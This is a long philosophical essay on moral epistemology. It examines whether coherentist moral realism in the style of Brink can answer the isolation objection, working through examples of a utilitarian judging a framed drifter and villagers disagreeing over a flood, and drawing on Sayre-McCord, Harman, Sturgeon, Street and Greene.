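Brink's naturalism offers an account of how a spontaneous judgment could be connected with a moral fact. He holds that natural facts constitute moral facts. In *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, Yasenchuk (1995) explains what Brink means by "constitute". Suppose a basic property *G* realises another property *F*, so that a thing has *F* by having *G*. If only *G* could have realised *F*, they are the same property. If something else could have, *G* constitutes *F* without being identical to it. Wrongness would be a case of constitution. When someone sets fire to a cat for fun, the wrongness might consist in the cat's pain and the person's reasons for causing it, but when Marta lied to her brother about his inheritance, it consisted in something else.

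"Wrong" doesn't mean the same as any description of natural facts, and Brink thinks it doesn't have to. Water is H2O, although nobody could discover this by thinking about the meaning of "water". So a critic can't refute him by showing that the meanings differ. *A Realist Reply* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarizes his position simply as the view that being wrong is a property of an action in the way that weighing ten pounds is a property.

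Brink (1984) had already defended the outline of this view in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, a reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie argued that objective moral facts would be "queer", meaning that they would be unlike anything else in the world and that people would need some peculiar faculty to know about them. Brink answers that moral facts can supervene on non-moral ones, so that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. He adds that a realist with a coherentist theory of justification has no need of a peculiar faculty. On this account, people learn about pain, deception and broken promises by ordinary means, and they work out the moral significance of these things by making their beliefs cohere.

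Brink's reply makes progress against the isolation objection as critics usually state it. When Tomas watches the water reach the first house, he sees a family losing its home, and what he sees causes his judgment about the council's decision. If the decision was wrong and natural facts constitute moral facts, what he sees may also be part of what makes the decision wrong. His judgment would then be connected with the moral facts.

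This may not be the connection Brink needs. Someone else from the valley could watch the same family, with the same view of the water, and feel that the council had done the right thing. His judgment would be connected with the same natural facts. Naturalism explains how moral judgments could respond to moral facts without a special sense, but not which people are responding correctly. The philosopher Gilbert Harman goes further and suspects that upbringing and psychology can explain the judgments without any moral facts.

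### A utilitarian and an innocent man

Petra is a convinced act utilitarian, so she believes people ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. She hears about a magistrate in a town where someone has murdered a child. A crowd is about to attack the district where it believes the killer lives, and the magistrate expects several people to die. He can prevent the attack by framing an innocent drifter. The drifter will hang, and nobody will ever find out. Petra's theory implies that the magistrate ought to frame him, but she can't help judging that it would be wrong.

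Philosophers often treat a conflict like this as a refutation. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, begins with a well-known example in which a doctor could save five dying patients by killing one healthy man for his organs. The argument is that act utilitarianism must be false because it implies that the doctor should kill the man, which almost everyone judges to be wrong. As Fanselow notes, this argument is invalid as it stands. It needs a premise about when a judgment is a good enough reason to reject a theory. Not every judgment can be a good enough reason, because people's judgments about cases sometimes contradict one another.

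On BonJour's model, the missing premise is a belief about reliability. Petra spontaneously judges that framing the drifter would be wrong. She is calm, knows the facts, and has no stake in what happens to him. If she also believes that such judgments are usually true in these conditions, she has a reason to think this one is true, and that reason doesn't come from her theory.

Petra might doubt that her judgment is spontaneous. She can't have inferred it from utilitarianism, which implies the opposite. But she may have learned as a child that one must never punish the innocent, and applied the rule so quickly that she didn't notice. Detail, which BonJour treats as a sign of spontaneity, doesn't help her much. The chemist sees more in the test tube than any prediction contained, but Petra judges only that the act would be wrong, which the childhood rule already implies.

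Suppose she decides that it is spontaneous. Her theory doesn't yet have to change, because it implies that the magistrate should frame the drifter only when it is combined with certain factual assumptions. Yasenchuk says Brink and his allies borrow this point from the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who argued that scientists can only test a hypothesis together with other assumptions. (Yasenchuk himself denies that anyone can test moral principles in this way.) So Petra can question the assumptions. The secret might leak, and if people learned that magistrates framed the innocent, they would stop trusting the courts. But when she supposes that the secret will never leak, she still judges that framing the man would be wrong.

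She might then say that the judgment is a useful illusion. People with a horror of framing the innocent generally do more good than people without it, so parents and teachers encourage it, and it persists in the rare case where it is misplaced. Some optical illusions also persist after people have measured the lines and found them equal. Petra can't get rid of her judgment, which shows that she didn't choose it but doesn't show that it is true.

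This explanation creates a problem for Petra, who became a utilitarian partly because she judged, just as spontaneously, that it is wrong to let people suffer for nothing. If she dismisses all such judgments, she loses much of her reason for accepting utilitarianism, and her moral beliefs no longer meet anything like BonJour's observation requirement. If she dismisses only the judgment about the drifter, she needs a reason, besides its conflict with her theory, to think it less reliable than the others.

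A rough calculation shows how much depends on her beliefs about reliability. Suppose that at first she is 90 per cent confident that framing the drifter would be permissible, because her theory implies that it would. She thinks that if it were wrong, she would have a 90 per cent chance of judging it wrong, and that if it were permissible, she would still have a 30 per cent chance of doing so. After she makes the judgment, her confidence that framing him is permissible should be

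(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.75.

Her theory and the facts of the case together imply that framing him is permissible, so if she is certain of those facts, she can't be more than 75 per cent confident in the theory. But if she thinks her upbringing gave her a 90 per cent chance of judging it wrong whether or not it is wrong, the judgment leaves her confidence at 90 per cent.

A single judgment like this might not be enough to change her mind. But if she has the same trouble with the doctor and the organs, and with a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard, her theory has several exceptions, and BonJour counts unexplained anomalies against a system's coherence. She might switch to rule utilitarianism, on which people should follow the rules that would produce the most happiness if everyone accepted them. A rule against framing innocent people is probably one of these,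 so her new theory would fit the judgment and keep most of what attracted her to the old one. Judgments she didn't choose or want would then have changed her theory, as observations do in science. Whether the change brought her closer to the truth would depend on whether the 90 and the 30 were the right numbers, and she took both from her own beliefs.

### Daniels's analogy with perception

Daniels thought it was too early for critics to demand an account of why considered moral judgments are reliable. People relied on their eyes for thousands of years before anyone knew how light, the retina and the brain produce vision. They began with observations they couldn't vindicate, looked for theories that systematised and explained those observations, and eventually developed an account of why observation is mostly reliable. Considered moral judgments might go through the same process. If so, it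 is unreasonable to demand an account of their reliability before the process begins.

Fanselow accepts that this could happen. He adds that occasional errors don't show that moral judgment is generally unreliable, just as errors in the dark or at a distance don't show that eyesight is. But he objects that the process could also end in a debunking explanation, which would account for our moral judgments in a way that shows them to be unreliable. Several philosophers have offered such explanations. Peter Singer suggests that many of our judgments derive from "discarded religious systems", from warped views of sex, or from customs that groups once needed to survive. Joshua Greene traces many of them to emotional responses to features of a situation that don't matter morally. Daniels never described the vindicating account he hoped for, so nobody can compare it with these. Fanselow concludes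 that the reply is at best inconclusive.

The history of perception also supports Daniels less than it seems to. Before anyone understood optics, people who reached for a cup where they saw one usually found it there. Because they could check what they saw by touch, they had good evidence that eyesight was reliable and lacked only an explanation of why. In ethics, both the evidence that considered judgments are reliable and the explanation of why they would be are in dispute.

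### Correcting bad inputs

Fanselow thinks Daniels conceded too much by accepting that reflective equilibrium needs any general account of why moral judgments are reliable. He prefers what he calls the corrective reply, which distinguishes the judgments a person starts with from those she ends with. To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she may have to revise every judgment she began with. If the method can correct bad judgments so thoroughly, its defenders needn't show the initial ones were reliable. Fanselow finds few explicit statements of this reply, but he says Rawls, Daniels and Brink (1989, 141–142) all come very close to stating it.

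The underlying argument is that people can scrutinise a belief only by using other beliefs. Fanselow uses Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their boat at sea, who must stand on one part of it while they replace another. Wide reflective equilibrium brings all of a person's relevant beliefs to bear on each moral judgment, so he thinks no other method could examine the judgment more severely. Knight defended a related position in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, where he argued that background theories and other people's beliefs can clear considered judgments of bias and prejudice. But he also argued that the judgments have enough initial credibility to start from, and described the method as a balance between coherentism and a fallible kind of foundationalism.

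Fanselow's main worry about the corrective reply is that it lets people choose which of their beliefs to revise. He imagines a dogmatist who holds one moral belief so strongly that he would give up any other belief to keep it. Suppose the dogmatist is certain that people of noble birth deserve better treatment than everyone else. He learns that noble families are no wiser or kinder than others, and that their ancestors mostly acquired their titles by force. He also believes that nobody deserves better treatment for something an ancestor did. The method requires him to remove the conflict, and he does so by abandoning the principle about ancestors. He will keep his belief about noble birth whatever else he learns. Fanselow considers it unacceptable for a theory of justification to count this as justified.

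Brandt had proposed a more definite procedure, although he rejected reflective equilibrium himself. A person would give each belief a number for how strongly she holds it and resolve conflicts by keeping the total as high as possible. This doesn't stop the dogmatist, because if his belief about noble birth scores 100 and ten beliefs that conflict with it score 5 each, he would have to give up the ten.

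Fanselow's solution is to replace the person's own choice with a rule. When her beliefs conflict, she should keep whichever one contributes most to the coherence of her beliefs as a whole, however strongly she holds the others. The dogmatist's belief explains little and conflicts with a great deal, so he would have to give it up. Fanselow also thinks this rule explains why the intuitions that survive reflective equilibrium are credible, since their credibility comes from what they contribute to coherence.

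Fanselow's rule deals with a stubborn person whose favourite belief fits badly with the rest. But a spontaneous judgment that contradicts a well-developed theory usually fits badly too. Petra's utilitarianism explains hundreds of her other moral beliefs, while her judgment about the drifter explains almost nothing. Unless she has firm beliefs about the reliability of such judgments, the rule seems to require her to drop it. Tomas's code already explains why he would pity the people downstream, so he could follow the rule conscientiously, discard what he felt as the water reached the first house, and conclude that the council was right.

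## Replies that deny the need for observational input

If Sayre-McCord is right about what justification is, Tomas could discard what he felt on the riverbank and still be justified in thinking the council was right. BonJour required a system of beliefs to treat some spontaneous beliefs as reliable, and Brink's reply extends that requirement to ethics. Sayre-McCord drops it because he thinks critics have misunderstood what coherentists say about coherence. Constructivists can drop it too, since they think moral truth comes out of reflection and there are no further moral facts to observe.

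### Coherence as a measure of reasons

Sayre-McCord agrees with his critics that coherence is no reason to think beliefs true, but he doesn't think coherentists need it to be one. He holds that for a belief to be justified is for it to cohere with the person's other beliefs, but that the content of those other beliefs is what justifies it.

His analogy is with expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. Getting soaked has a value of −10 for her, and carrying an umbrella all day has a value of −2. Her expected utility is −2 if she takes the umbrella and 0.4 × (−10) = −4 if she leaves it, so on the standard theory of rational choice she should take it. Her reasons for taking it are the chance of rain and how much she hates getting wet. That taking it maximises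 her expected utility only reflects the balance of the reasons she already has, and isn't a further reason.

In the same way, a person's reasons for thinking that Marta wronged her brother are that Marta lied to him about his inheritance and that such lies are wrong. The coherence of this belief with the person's other beliefs reflects how well they support it, but adds no further support. So Sayre-McCord thinks that people need reasons for their beliefs, except for beliefs that are only permissively justified, but he denies that they also need a separate reason to trust the whole set. He thinks nothing could supply such a reason, because a person who set all her beliefs aside would have no grounds for believing anything.

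This also explains why people don't have to adopt someone else's outlook just because it is more coherent than their own. Sayre-McCord imagines arguing with a utilitarian while believing that wilful murder is always wrong, that a sadist's pleasure is worthless, and that motives matter. He has no single principle that unites these beliefs, whereas the utilitarian has one that unites hers. He can admit that her beliefs are more coherent than his. Her principle also explains many judgments they share, and he can count that in its favour. But he may still be justified in rejecting it if his other beliefs count against it on balance.

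In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) had been much more critical of coherence. He used "coherence" only for how a theory's principles relate to one another, not for how well they fit anyone's judgments. He expected people's moral intuitions to support conflicting principles, and argued that the coherence of a working moral theory is overwhelming evidence that the theory is wrong.

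### How experience enters without privilege

On this account, whether a spontaneous belief is justified depends on the person's other beliefs, as with any belief. The belief about the dog is therefore positively justified, and the certainty about the lottery is unjustified. A spontaneous belief that the person's other beliefs neither support nor count against is permissively justified. Sayre-McCord expects few beliefs to stay permissively justified for long, because a person who learns more usually finds either some support for the belief or some reason to drop it.

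Tomas's judgment on the riverbank looks more like the lottery hunch, since his code had led him to expect misplaced pity. A newcomer to the valley who had never thought about pity or outsiders could make the same judgment and be permissively justified in it.

But Tomas can't dismiss such judgments forever. According to Sayre-McCord, even an unjustified belief counts as some evidence, and a scientist who reasonably rejects each of a series of odd results as a mistake may eventually have to accept them all and give up her theory. To do this, she only needs to remember that they occurred. If Tomas watches several floods and has the same reaction each time, the best explanation may eventually be that his code is wrong. This improves on Fanselow's rule, under which Tomas might discard each judgment as it came. But it still depends on Tomas lacking a good explanation of the whole series, and misplaced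 pity could explain ten such reactions about as well as one.

Critics also charge that coherentism neglects experience. If an accident left someone's beliefs coherent but stopped them from responding to anything she saw or heard, the critics say, she would no longer be justified in holding them. Sayre-McCord answers that this depends on what the accident did. If her senses still give her evidence and she ignores it, she isn't justified, since a person is justified in holding a belief only if she holds it because her evidence supports it. If the accident cut off the evidence altogether, her situation is sad, but she may still be justified.

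The moral version of this answer is harder to accept. If Tomas feels sure the council has done wrong but refuses to take that conviction into account, he may be unjustified. But if his community had raised him so thoroughly in his code that he felt nothing as the water reached the houses, he would have less evidence against the code, and so a better claim to be justified in it. Sayre-McCord suspects that many people with repugnant views have plenty of evidence against those views, and he thinks they are unjustified to the extent that they hold them out of prejudice, fear or self-interest. But he accepts that someone raised in a sufficiently distorted environment could be justified in such views.

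### Equal evidence and unequal luck

Sayre-McCord considers two women who have exactly the same beliefs and reason in the same way. One is living the life she thinks she is living, and the other is connected to a virtual reality machine. He says they are equally justified, since the deceived woman has no reason to suspect anything, though they are not equally well placed to know about the world.

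The deceived woman has false beliefs because her surroundings differ from the other woman's. But if outsiders' suffering matters, it presumably matters everywhere, so two people who hold the same basic moral principles are either both right or both wrong, and can differ only in how they came to hold them.

Suppose Ines's code is true, and a teacher who has somehow discovered this teaches it to her pupils. A teacher in another town chooses between Ines's code and Tomas's by lot each year, and teaches either one equally well. This year he draws Ines's. His pupils now have the same beliefs and evidence as the first teacher's, so the two groups are equally justified, although his pupils were lucky. His pupils from last year, who learned Tomas's code, may be just as justified in believing a false one.

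Sayre-McCord therefore accepts that moral beliefs can be justified even if nothing connects them with the moral facts. He rejects the isolation argument's claim that beliefs are unjustified if only luck could make them true. This is a consistent answer to a critic who wants to refute coherentism. But a realist who worries that her moral beliefs are isolated wants to know whether they are likely to be true, and being justified in this sense doesn't show that they are. In *Epistemology, Moral*, Sayre-McCord (2013) admits that the judgments people start from might be the beginning of "elaborate fictions with no basis in fact". He adds that physicists and biologists also have to rely on claims from their own fields, so relying on some moral beliefs to support others is not in itself a vice.

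He does think that justification is indirectly connected with truth. Good reasoning tends to move people towards the truth in the long run, provided that their information is accurate. He suggests as a model a result from probability theory about people who start with different opinions of a coin. Suppose one person expects heads 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, each as firmly as if she had seen ten tosses. They then watch a thousand tosses, of which 500 come up heads. The first should now expect heads (8 + 500)/1,010 = 50.3 per cent of the time and the second (2 + 500)/1,010 = 49.7 per cent, so their estimates are close to each other and to the truth.

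The proviso about accurate information matters. If they had relied on a friend who misreported one head in ten as a tail, they would have been told of roughly 450 heads and reached estimates of 45.3 and 44.8 per cent. They would still nearly agree, but both would be wrong. Moral judgments that share a bias could mislead people in the same way. Ines and Tomas might not even agree, since they may react differently to the same flood.

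Sayre-McCord partly qualifies his defense of the isolated believer. He is inclined to think that people wouldn't be justified in believing some moral principles unless they also thought that the truth of those principles helped to explain why they believed them. He doesn't require this of everyone, since someone who had never thought about where her beliefs came from could be justified without it. But isolation can undermine justification once a person has reason to suspect it. If one of the second teacher's pupils found out about the lots, for example, she would have a strong reason to doubt her code.

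A person who asks where her moral beliefs came from may use other moral beliefs in her answer. Sayre-McCord, for example, thinks an institution's injustice can explain the unrest it causes. Tomas could say that the valley's community broke down one year because people had neglected their duties to one another, and that living through it taught him what those duties were. His explanation would cohere with his moral code whether or not the code was true.

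### Making moral truth depend on reflection

Constructivists hold that a true moral claim is true because it would survive suitable reflection. If so, people who have reflected suitably can't have missed the moral facts. Rawls took this view of justice in 1980, holding that the principles of justice are the ones people would choose under fair conditions, and that there are no facts about justice apart from that procedure. But his procedure assumes that people are free and equal, which is already a moral claim. A critic can raise the isolation objection again by asking what connects that assumption with the truth.

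Sharon Street avoids this by applying constructivism to every judgment about reasons. On her view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other judgments about reasons. The standards of scrutiny come partly from what it is to value something. For example, someone who knows she must leave now to catch a train, but sees no reason to leave, doesn't really think she has an overriding reason to catch it, even if she claims to. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to make the view more exact by giving a meaning for "ought". Roughly, a claim about what someone ought to do is true if her own evaluative attitudes entail it.

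People can still be wrong on this view. Ines may think that she has no reason to give to famine relief because the money never arrives. If it does arrive, her concern about suffering gives her a reason to donate, whatever she currently believes. But if she got all the relevant facts right and followed her values through to all their implications, she could not be mistaken about what she has reason to do. She needs observational input only to learn about the world in which she is acting, not to connect her values with moral facts outside them, since on this view there are no such facts.

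The drawback is that different starting points can lead to different truths. Suppose Ines and Tomas each have a vote on the sluice, and each one's code passes every test its owner could apply. Then Ines ought to vote to keep the sluice shut, Tomas ought to vote to open it, and neither has made a mistake. The people downstream can plead with Tomas or try to stop him, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has most reason to vote the other way.

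Street's view also implies that what the council's members have reason to do depends on their values, not on Ines's. If they all share Tomas's values, her belief that they have most reason to keep the sluice shut is false, however well it coheres with her other beliefs. She could find this out by talking to them, so this is not the hopeless kind of isolation that worries realists. But the implication is odd, because most people who condemn a decision don't think that the values of those who made it could make that judgment false.

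An unwelcome implication of this view is clearer in Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and makes no errors of fact or logic. Street accepts that he would have most reason to torture people, but she thinks that nobody real is much like him and that everyone else would have excellent reasons to lock him up. A realist will reply that his victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop, whatever he values.

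Kantian constructivists hope to avoid this consequence. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value her own capacity to set ends for herself, and must then value the same capacity in everyone else. If she is right, Tomas is already committed to caring about outsiders, and further reflection would bring his view closer to Ines's. Street denies that merely valuing something commits a person to so much. The doubtful step is from valuing one's own capacity to valuing other people's. Tomas could think that his own ends matter to him because they are his, and that his neighbours' ends matter to him because his neighbours share his burdens, and see no contradiction in not extending this concern to outsiders.

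Brink can't accept either form of constructivism, because he thinks moral facts don't depend on what anyone would believe after reflection. Street's main reason for rejecting realism is an argument about evolution, so her case doesn't rest on the isolation objection alone. Someone who is sure that Caligula has a reason to stop may prefer living with the risk of isolation to removing it this way.

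### The same methods without moral facts

Noncognitivists deny that moral judgments are attempts to describe facts. Silverstein discusses a version on which agreeing that one morally ought to do something includes having some intention to do it. A moral judgment is then more like a decision or a command than a report, so there are no facts that a coherent set of such judgments could misdescribe.

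Silverstein argues that noncognitivists can use every method of reasoning that Brink, a realist, recommends. They can draw moral conclusions from moral premises by treating this as reasoning about imperatives. They can demand consistency, since someone who issues conflicting commands has made a mistake even if no command is true or false. They can test principles against judgments about cases, revise either, and prefer principles that justify or explain more. They can also hope that people with a common human nature would mostly agree about morality if they agreed about the facts and each made their own judgments coherent.

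Petra could be a noncognitivist. Her utilitarianism would then be the principle "Do whatever produces the most happiness", and her judgment about the drifter would be a refusal to approve of framing him. She could still revise the principle to fit the judgment, as she did when she thought she was looking for moral facts.

Some critics doubt that noncognitivists are entitled to all this. Peter Geach pointed out that people also use moral words without approving or condemning anything. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" hasn't condemned lying, and noncognitivists have to explain how the sentence can still be part of a valid argument. If they fail, that is a reason to think moral judgments state something true or false, but the reason comes from how moral language works, not from the coherence of anyone's moral beliefs.

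Silverstein finds only one important difference between coherentism in science and the noncognitivist's coherentism in ethics, which is the source of the "initial credibility" that a judgment about a particular case needs before it can be used to test principles. In science this credibility comes from observation, but for a noncognitivist it depends on what a person is willing to do or to approve of others doing, so it can't mean a likelihood of being true. Silverstein thinks it would be trivial for a realist to answer that science is committed to physical facts and ethics to moral ones, unless the moral facts make some difference to how people test their judgments. Petra would revise her principles in the same way whether her refusal to approve of framing the drifter was a response to a moral fact or only showed what she is willing to approve.

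## Whether spontaneous moral judgments respond to moral facts

Brink's reply to the isolation objection works only if Petra's judgment about the drifter was a response to a moral fact, but nothing in how she uses the judgment can show that it was. A judgment that a person didn't choose and that contradicts her theory connects her with the moral facts only if those facts played some part in producing it.

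Spontaneous judgments are neither inferred nor chosen, but many still have causes unrelated to their truth. A man sees an owl on his neighbour's roof and feels certain that someone in the house will die, even though he has long believed that omens are nonsense. His certainty comes from stories his grandmother told him. Prejudice works in the same way, as it did in the man whose parents taught him to despise a minority.

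### Having input and believing that one has it

BonJour's observation requirement was meant to deal with cases like these by requiring a person to have beliefs about which of her spontaneous beliefs are reliable. Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, argues that the requirement is ambiguous. It may mean only that a person must believe that some of her beliefs come from experience. A coherentist can accept that, but a person could meet this requirement without having any input. Or it may mean that some of her beliefs must really come from experience. That guarantees input, but justification then depends on something besides the relations among her beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist.

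BonJour had come to agree. In his book he had tried to block invented systems of belief by requiring that someone hold the system and live by it. Someone who tried to live by a system according to which people constantly see green skies would look up and not form the expected belief that the sky is green. By 1997 BonJour had noticed a flaw. To notice that she lacks this belief, a person must be aware of what she believes. If she can rely on that awareness without support from her other beliefs, it is a foundation. If she can't, the only test is whether the claim "I believe the sky is green" coheres with the rest of the system, and in the invented system it does. He concluded that coherentism can offer only "a semblance of empirical input".

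Haack rejects coherentism without returning to foundationalism. She compares justification to solving a crossword, where an entry has to fit both its clue, which experience supplies, and the entries that cross it. A coherentist is like someone who fills the grid with words that cross correctly without looking at the clues. A moral realist could adopt Haack's account but would have to say what the clues are in ethics.

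The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the moral reply than for BonJour's original theory. If someone's beliefs about the river really come from her eyes, they usually respond to the river. But a moral judgment can really come from outside a person's reasoning and still respond only to her upbringing, as the belief about the owl did. So the realist has to require that some moral judgments respond to moral facts. If she requires only that people believe this, both Ines and Tomas can meet the requirement. If she requires it to be true, the justification of their beliefs will depend on something outside those beliefs, and she has given up coherentism about justification.

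Brink could remain a coherentist about justification by making the requirement a condition of moral knowledge instead. He would then have to accept, as Sayre-McCord does, that justified moral beliefs could be isolated from the moral facts, but he could still claim that ours are not actually isolated. Whether that claim is true depends on what causes our moral judgments.

### The burning cat and the vapour trail

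Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts play no part in causing spontaneous moral judgments. He compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a ..." with someone who turns a corner, sees children about to set fire to a cat, and thinks that they are doing something wrong. Both make the judgment at once, and both rely on what they already believe, since someone who knew no physics would see only a streak of vapour.

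The two judgments have different explanations. The proton caused the trail, light from the trail reached the physicist's eye, and her training led her to judge that a proton was there. Without the proton, we can't explain the trail. To explain the moral judgment, we need only say that the observer saw the children with the cat and was raised to condemn cruelty. Adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing further. Yasenchuk points out that we have a fair idea of how a proton produces a trail, but no idea of how wrongness could affect anyone's eyes or brain.

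Brink might reply that he claimed credibility only for considered judgments, not spontaneous ones. Yasenchuk thinks this makes little difference. Harman's physicist is presumably sober and paying attention, so the fair comparison is with someone who judges the children under equally good conditions. Her upbringing and the sight of the cat would explain that judgment just as well.

Nicholas Sturgeon's answer starts from an ordinary test of whether one thing helps to explain another, which is whether the second would have happened without the first. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have had to be doing something else, such as drying the cat with a towel, and the observer would not have thought they were doing wrong. By this test, the wrongness of what they did helps to explain her judgment.

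Harman instead wants us to imagine that the children burn the cat exactly as before but that doing so isn't wrong. Sturgeon replies that if burning a cat for fun is wrong, this is impossible, because two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. He likewise argues that Hitler could not have had the same character in the same situation without being depraved. These replies assume that some things really are wrong. Sturgeon is entitled to assume this here because Harman's charge was that moral facts would be irrelevant even if there were any.

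Yasenchuk objects that Sturgeon has skewed the test. A positive throat culture is normally evidence of an infection, but it is poor evidence if a technician with dirty hands may have contaminated the dish, because the contamination could have produced the same result. Sturgeon's comparison has the same fault, because when he takes away the wrongness he also takes away the fire, and the missing fire is enough to explain why the observer no longer objects. Yasenchuk adds that we can't ignore Harman's supposition just because it is impossible. To see whether a law of physics helps to explain how a body falls, we ask how the body would have fallen if the law had been false, even though the law makes that impossible.

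A different test, which Yasenchuk takes from Evan Jobe, keeps what the observer sees the same. Suppose the children are burning a cushion that looks like a real cat from the corner. No animal suffers and they do nothing wrong, but the observer still condemns them. Jobe concludes that the wrongness made no difference to the judgment. This test is too severe, so it is easier to answer than the charge of skewing. A good enough model of a dog would make someone believe there is a dog at her feet, but that doesn't show that real dogs have nothing to do with people's beliefs about dogs.

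For example, suppose the man who saw the owl holds that being cursed consists in having an owl on the roof, much as Brink holds that an act's wrongness consists in certain natural facts about it. If he is right, his belief that the house is cursed passes Sturgeon's test, because if the house had not been cursed, there would have been no owl on it and he would not have believed it was cursed. This gives nobody a reason to believe in curses, since it shows only that his beliefs would respond to curses of this kind if there were any.

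The same is true on the riverbank. If Ines's code is true, Tomas's feeling that the council did wrong passes the test, because without the flooded houses the council would have done no wrong and he would have felt nothing. The other man from the valley watched the same family and felt that the council had done right. If Tomas's code is true, that man's judgment passes too, because without crops to save, opening the sluice would not have been right and he wouldn't have approved. Sturgeon's test can show that a judgment responds to a moral fact only after someone has decided which moral code is true.

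### Explaining protests with injustice

Brink also argues that some events can't be explained properly without moral facts. China adopted its one-child policy because its population was growing too fast for its economy. Listing the particular births that made up that growth would be a worse explanation, since the government would have done the same if different babies had been born. Brink thinks the injustice of apartheid explains the protests against it in a similar way, since people would still have protested if the government had been unjust through somewhat different laws.

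Yasenchuk replies that this works only if the protests would have happened whatever form the injustice took. But an equally unjust government might face few protests or none if it relied on propaganda and generous payments to its supporters, or kept its subjects drugged and contented. Moral judgments raise the same problem. Suppose that eating meat is wrong. The person who condemned the children with the cat might walk past the same children eating hamburgers and think nothing of it. If both acts are wrong and she reacts to only one, she doesn't seem to be reacting to wrongness in general.

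Brink could say that the observer is reacting to something narrower, the wrongness of burning a cat. But then the nonmoral fact that children are burning a cat is general enough to fully explain her reaction, since the same description applies to any cat and any children.

The hamburger example doesn't quite refute Brink, since something can respond to a property without responding to every instance of it. Human eyes respond to light but miss infrared light. People might likewise notice cruelty to cats but miss wrongs that are familiar or out of sight. But physicists know what eyes miss because other instruments detect it, and no such instrument exists for wrongness.

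In *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, Schechter reads Harman's argument as a demand that realists justify belief in moral facts by showing that those facts explain something. He thinks the argument shows that realism can't be the default view, which we should hold until someone refutes it. But he also thinks belief in moral facts might be justified even if they don't explain anyone's beliefs. Sayre-McCord, for example, has considered the view that people must rely on value judgments to decide which explanations are good, and that whatever entitles them to those judgments may also entitle them to moral ones. This could give a realist a reason to believe in moral facts, but it wouldn't show that Tomas's feeling on the riverbank was a response to one.

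### Judgments about imagined cases

Tomas had a flood in front of him, but what Petra judged was partly imaginary, because she held on to her judgment while supposing that nobody would ever find out about the drifter, which no real magistrate could guarantee. Philosophers often test moral theories on imaginary cases, such as the doctor who could cut up one patient to save five, whereas a chemist can't find out the colour of a precipitate by picturing the test tube.

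Silverstein turns this difference into a dilemma for Brink. If moral judgments report facts in the way that observations do, it seems that only actual cases should count as tests. But then moral philosophers would have to discard much of their evidence, and imaginary cases plainly do test moral theories. If Brink accepts imaginary cases, he must explain how anyone detects a moral fact in a situation that doesn't exist. A noncognitivist has no such difficulty, because people can decide what they would approve of without waiting for it to happen.

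Brink compares moral facts with facts about the mind. On his view, social and economic conditions can constitute racial injustice much as states of the brain can constitute a thought. Silverstein uses the comparison against him, arguing that nobody would try to discover whether a pattern of brain activity constitutes a thought by imagining the pattern and seeing what came to mind. If whether social and economic conditions constitute injustice is the same kind of factual question, imagining those conditions should be no more useful.

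Brink explains why thought experiments "play a larger role" in ethics than in science. People often consider it immoral to create a situation to test a moral theory, and the right conditions are often harder to produce. It would be wrong, for example, to frame a drifter to find out how one would judge the act. Silverstein replies that scientists face both obstacles too. A researcher may not infect children with a virus to see how ill they become, and imagining the infection wouldn't tell her. She has to wait for cases to occur naturally. Brink has explained why moral philosophers would want to use imaginary cases, but not why the results are evidence.

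He has a better answer in his own theory. If two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way, then an imaginary case has the same moral status as any real case that matches it. So Petra's judgment is also about every real drifter whom a magistrate might frame in those circumstances. She is judging how certain natural features are connected with wrongness, so she doesn't have to detect a moral fact in a town that doesn't exist.

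This removes the mystery Silverstein complains of, but it weakens the comparison with observation. The sight of a family losing its home caused Tomas's judgment, but Petra's drifter was imaginary, so her judgment must come from a disposition she already had. Such dispositions can be worth trusting. We can trust an experienced doctor's opinion about an imaginary patient, for example, because she has treated real patients and seen which of them recovered. Petra has also judged real cases, but nothing like a patient's recovery has ever shown her whether she judged them correctly.

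A realist could say instead that Petra grasps the connection just by understanding it, as people grasp simple truths of arithmetic. Ross held something close to this about promises. This view would explain why imaginary cases are as good as real ones, but the explanation is foundationalist and needs no analogy with observation.

### Evolution, emotion and causal isolation

Several philosophers have proposed explanations of people's moral dispositions that do not appeal to moral facts. Singer and Greene use such explanations to discredit some moral judgments while keeping others. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas about runaway trolleys. In one, a person can save five workmen by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.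 Most people approve of switching the trolley but not of pushing the man. Dilemmas like the second produced more activity in parts of the brain associated with emotion. Greene suggests that people react against harming someone at close quarters, and that this reaction does not track anything morally important.

Selim Berker, whose reply Fanselow cites, argues that the brain scans contribute very little to Greene's argument. They may show that one judgment involves more emotion than the other. But to conclude that we should distrust the more emotional judgment, Greene also needs the premise that physical closeness doesn't matter morally. Brain scans can't establish that premise because it is itself a moral judgment, so Greene has to trust one moral judgment in order to distrust another.

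Singer's version has a similar weakness. He holds that evolution explains why people favour their own group, but not why anyone would think a stranger's suffering matters just as much. He concludes that the second idea is more likely to come from reason, which would support Ines's code. But evolution also explains why people think suffering is bad, since animals that didn't mind being injured left fewer descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits a judgment, it also discredits the judgment that Ines's code starts from.

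Sharon Street applies the argument to all moral judgments. Natural selection favoured ancestors disposed to care for their children, return favours and punish cheats, and these dispositions shaped what people now value. A realist can say that selection had no relation to the moral facts, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had pushed people towards the truth. The realist can instead say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral facts. Street thinks this is poor science, because these dispositions would have helped them survive whether or not there were any moral facts.

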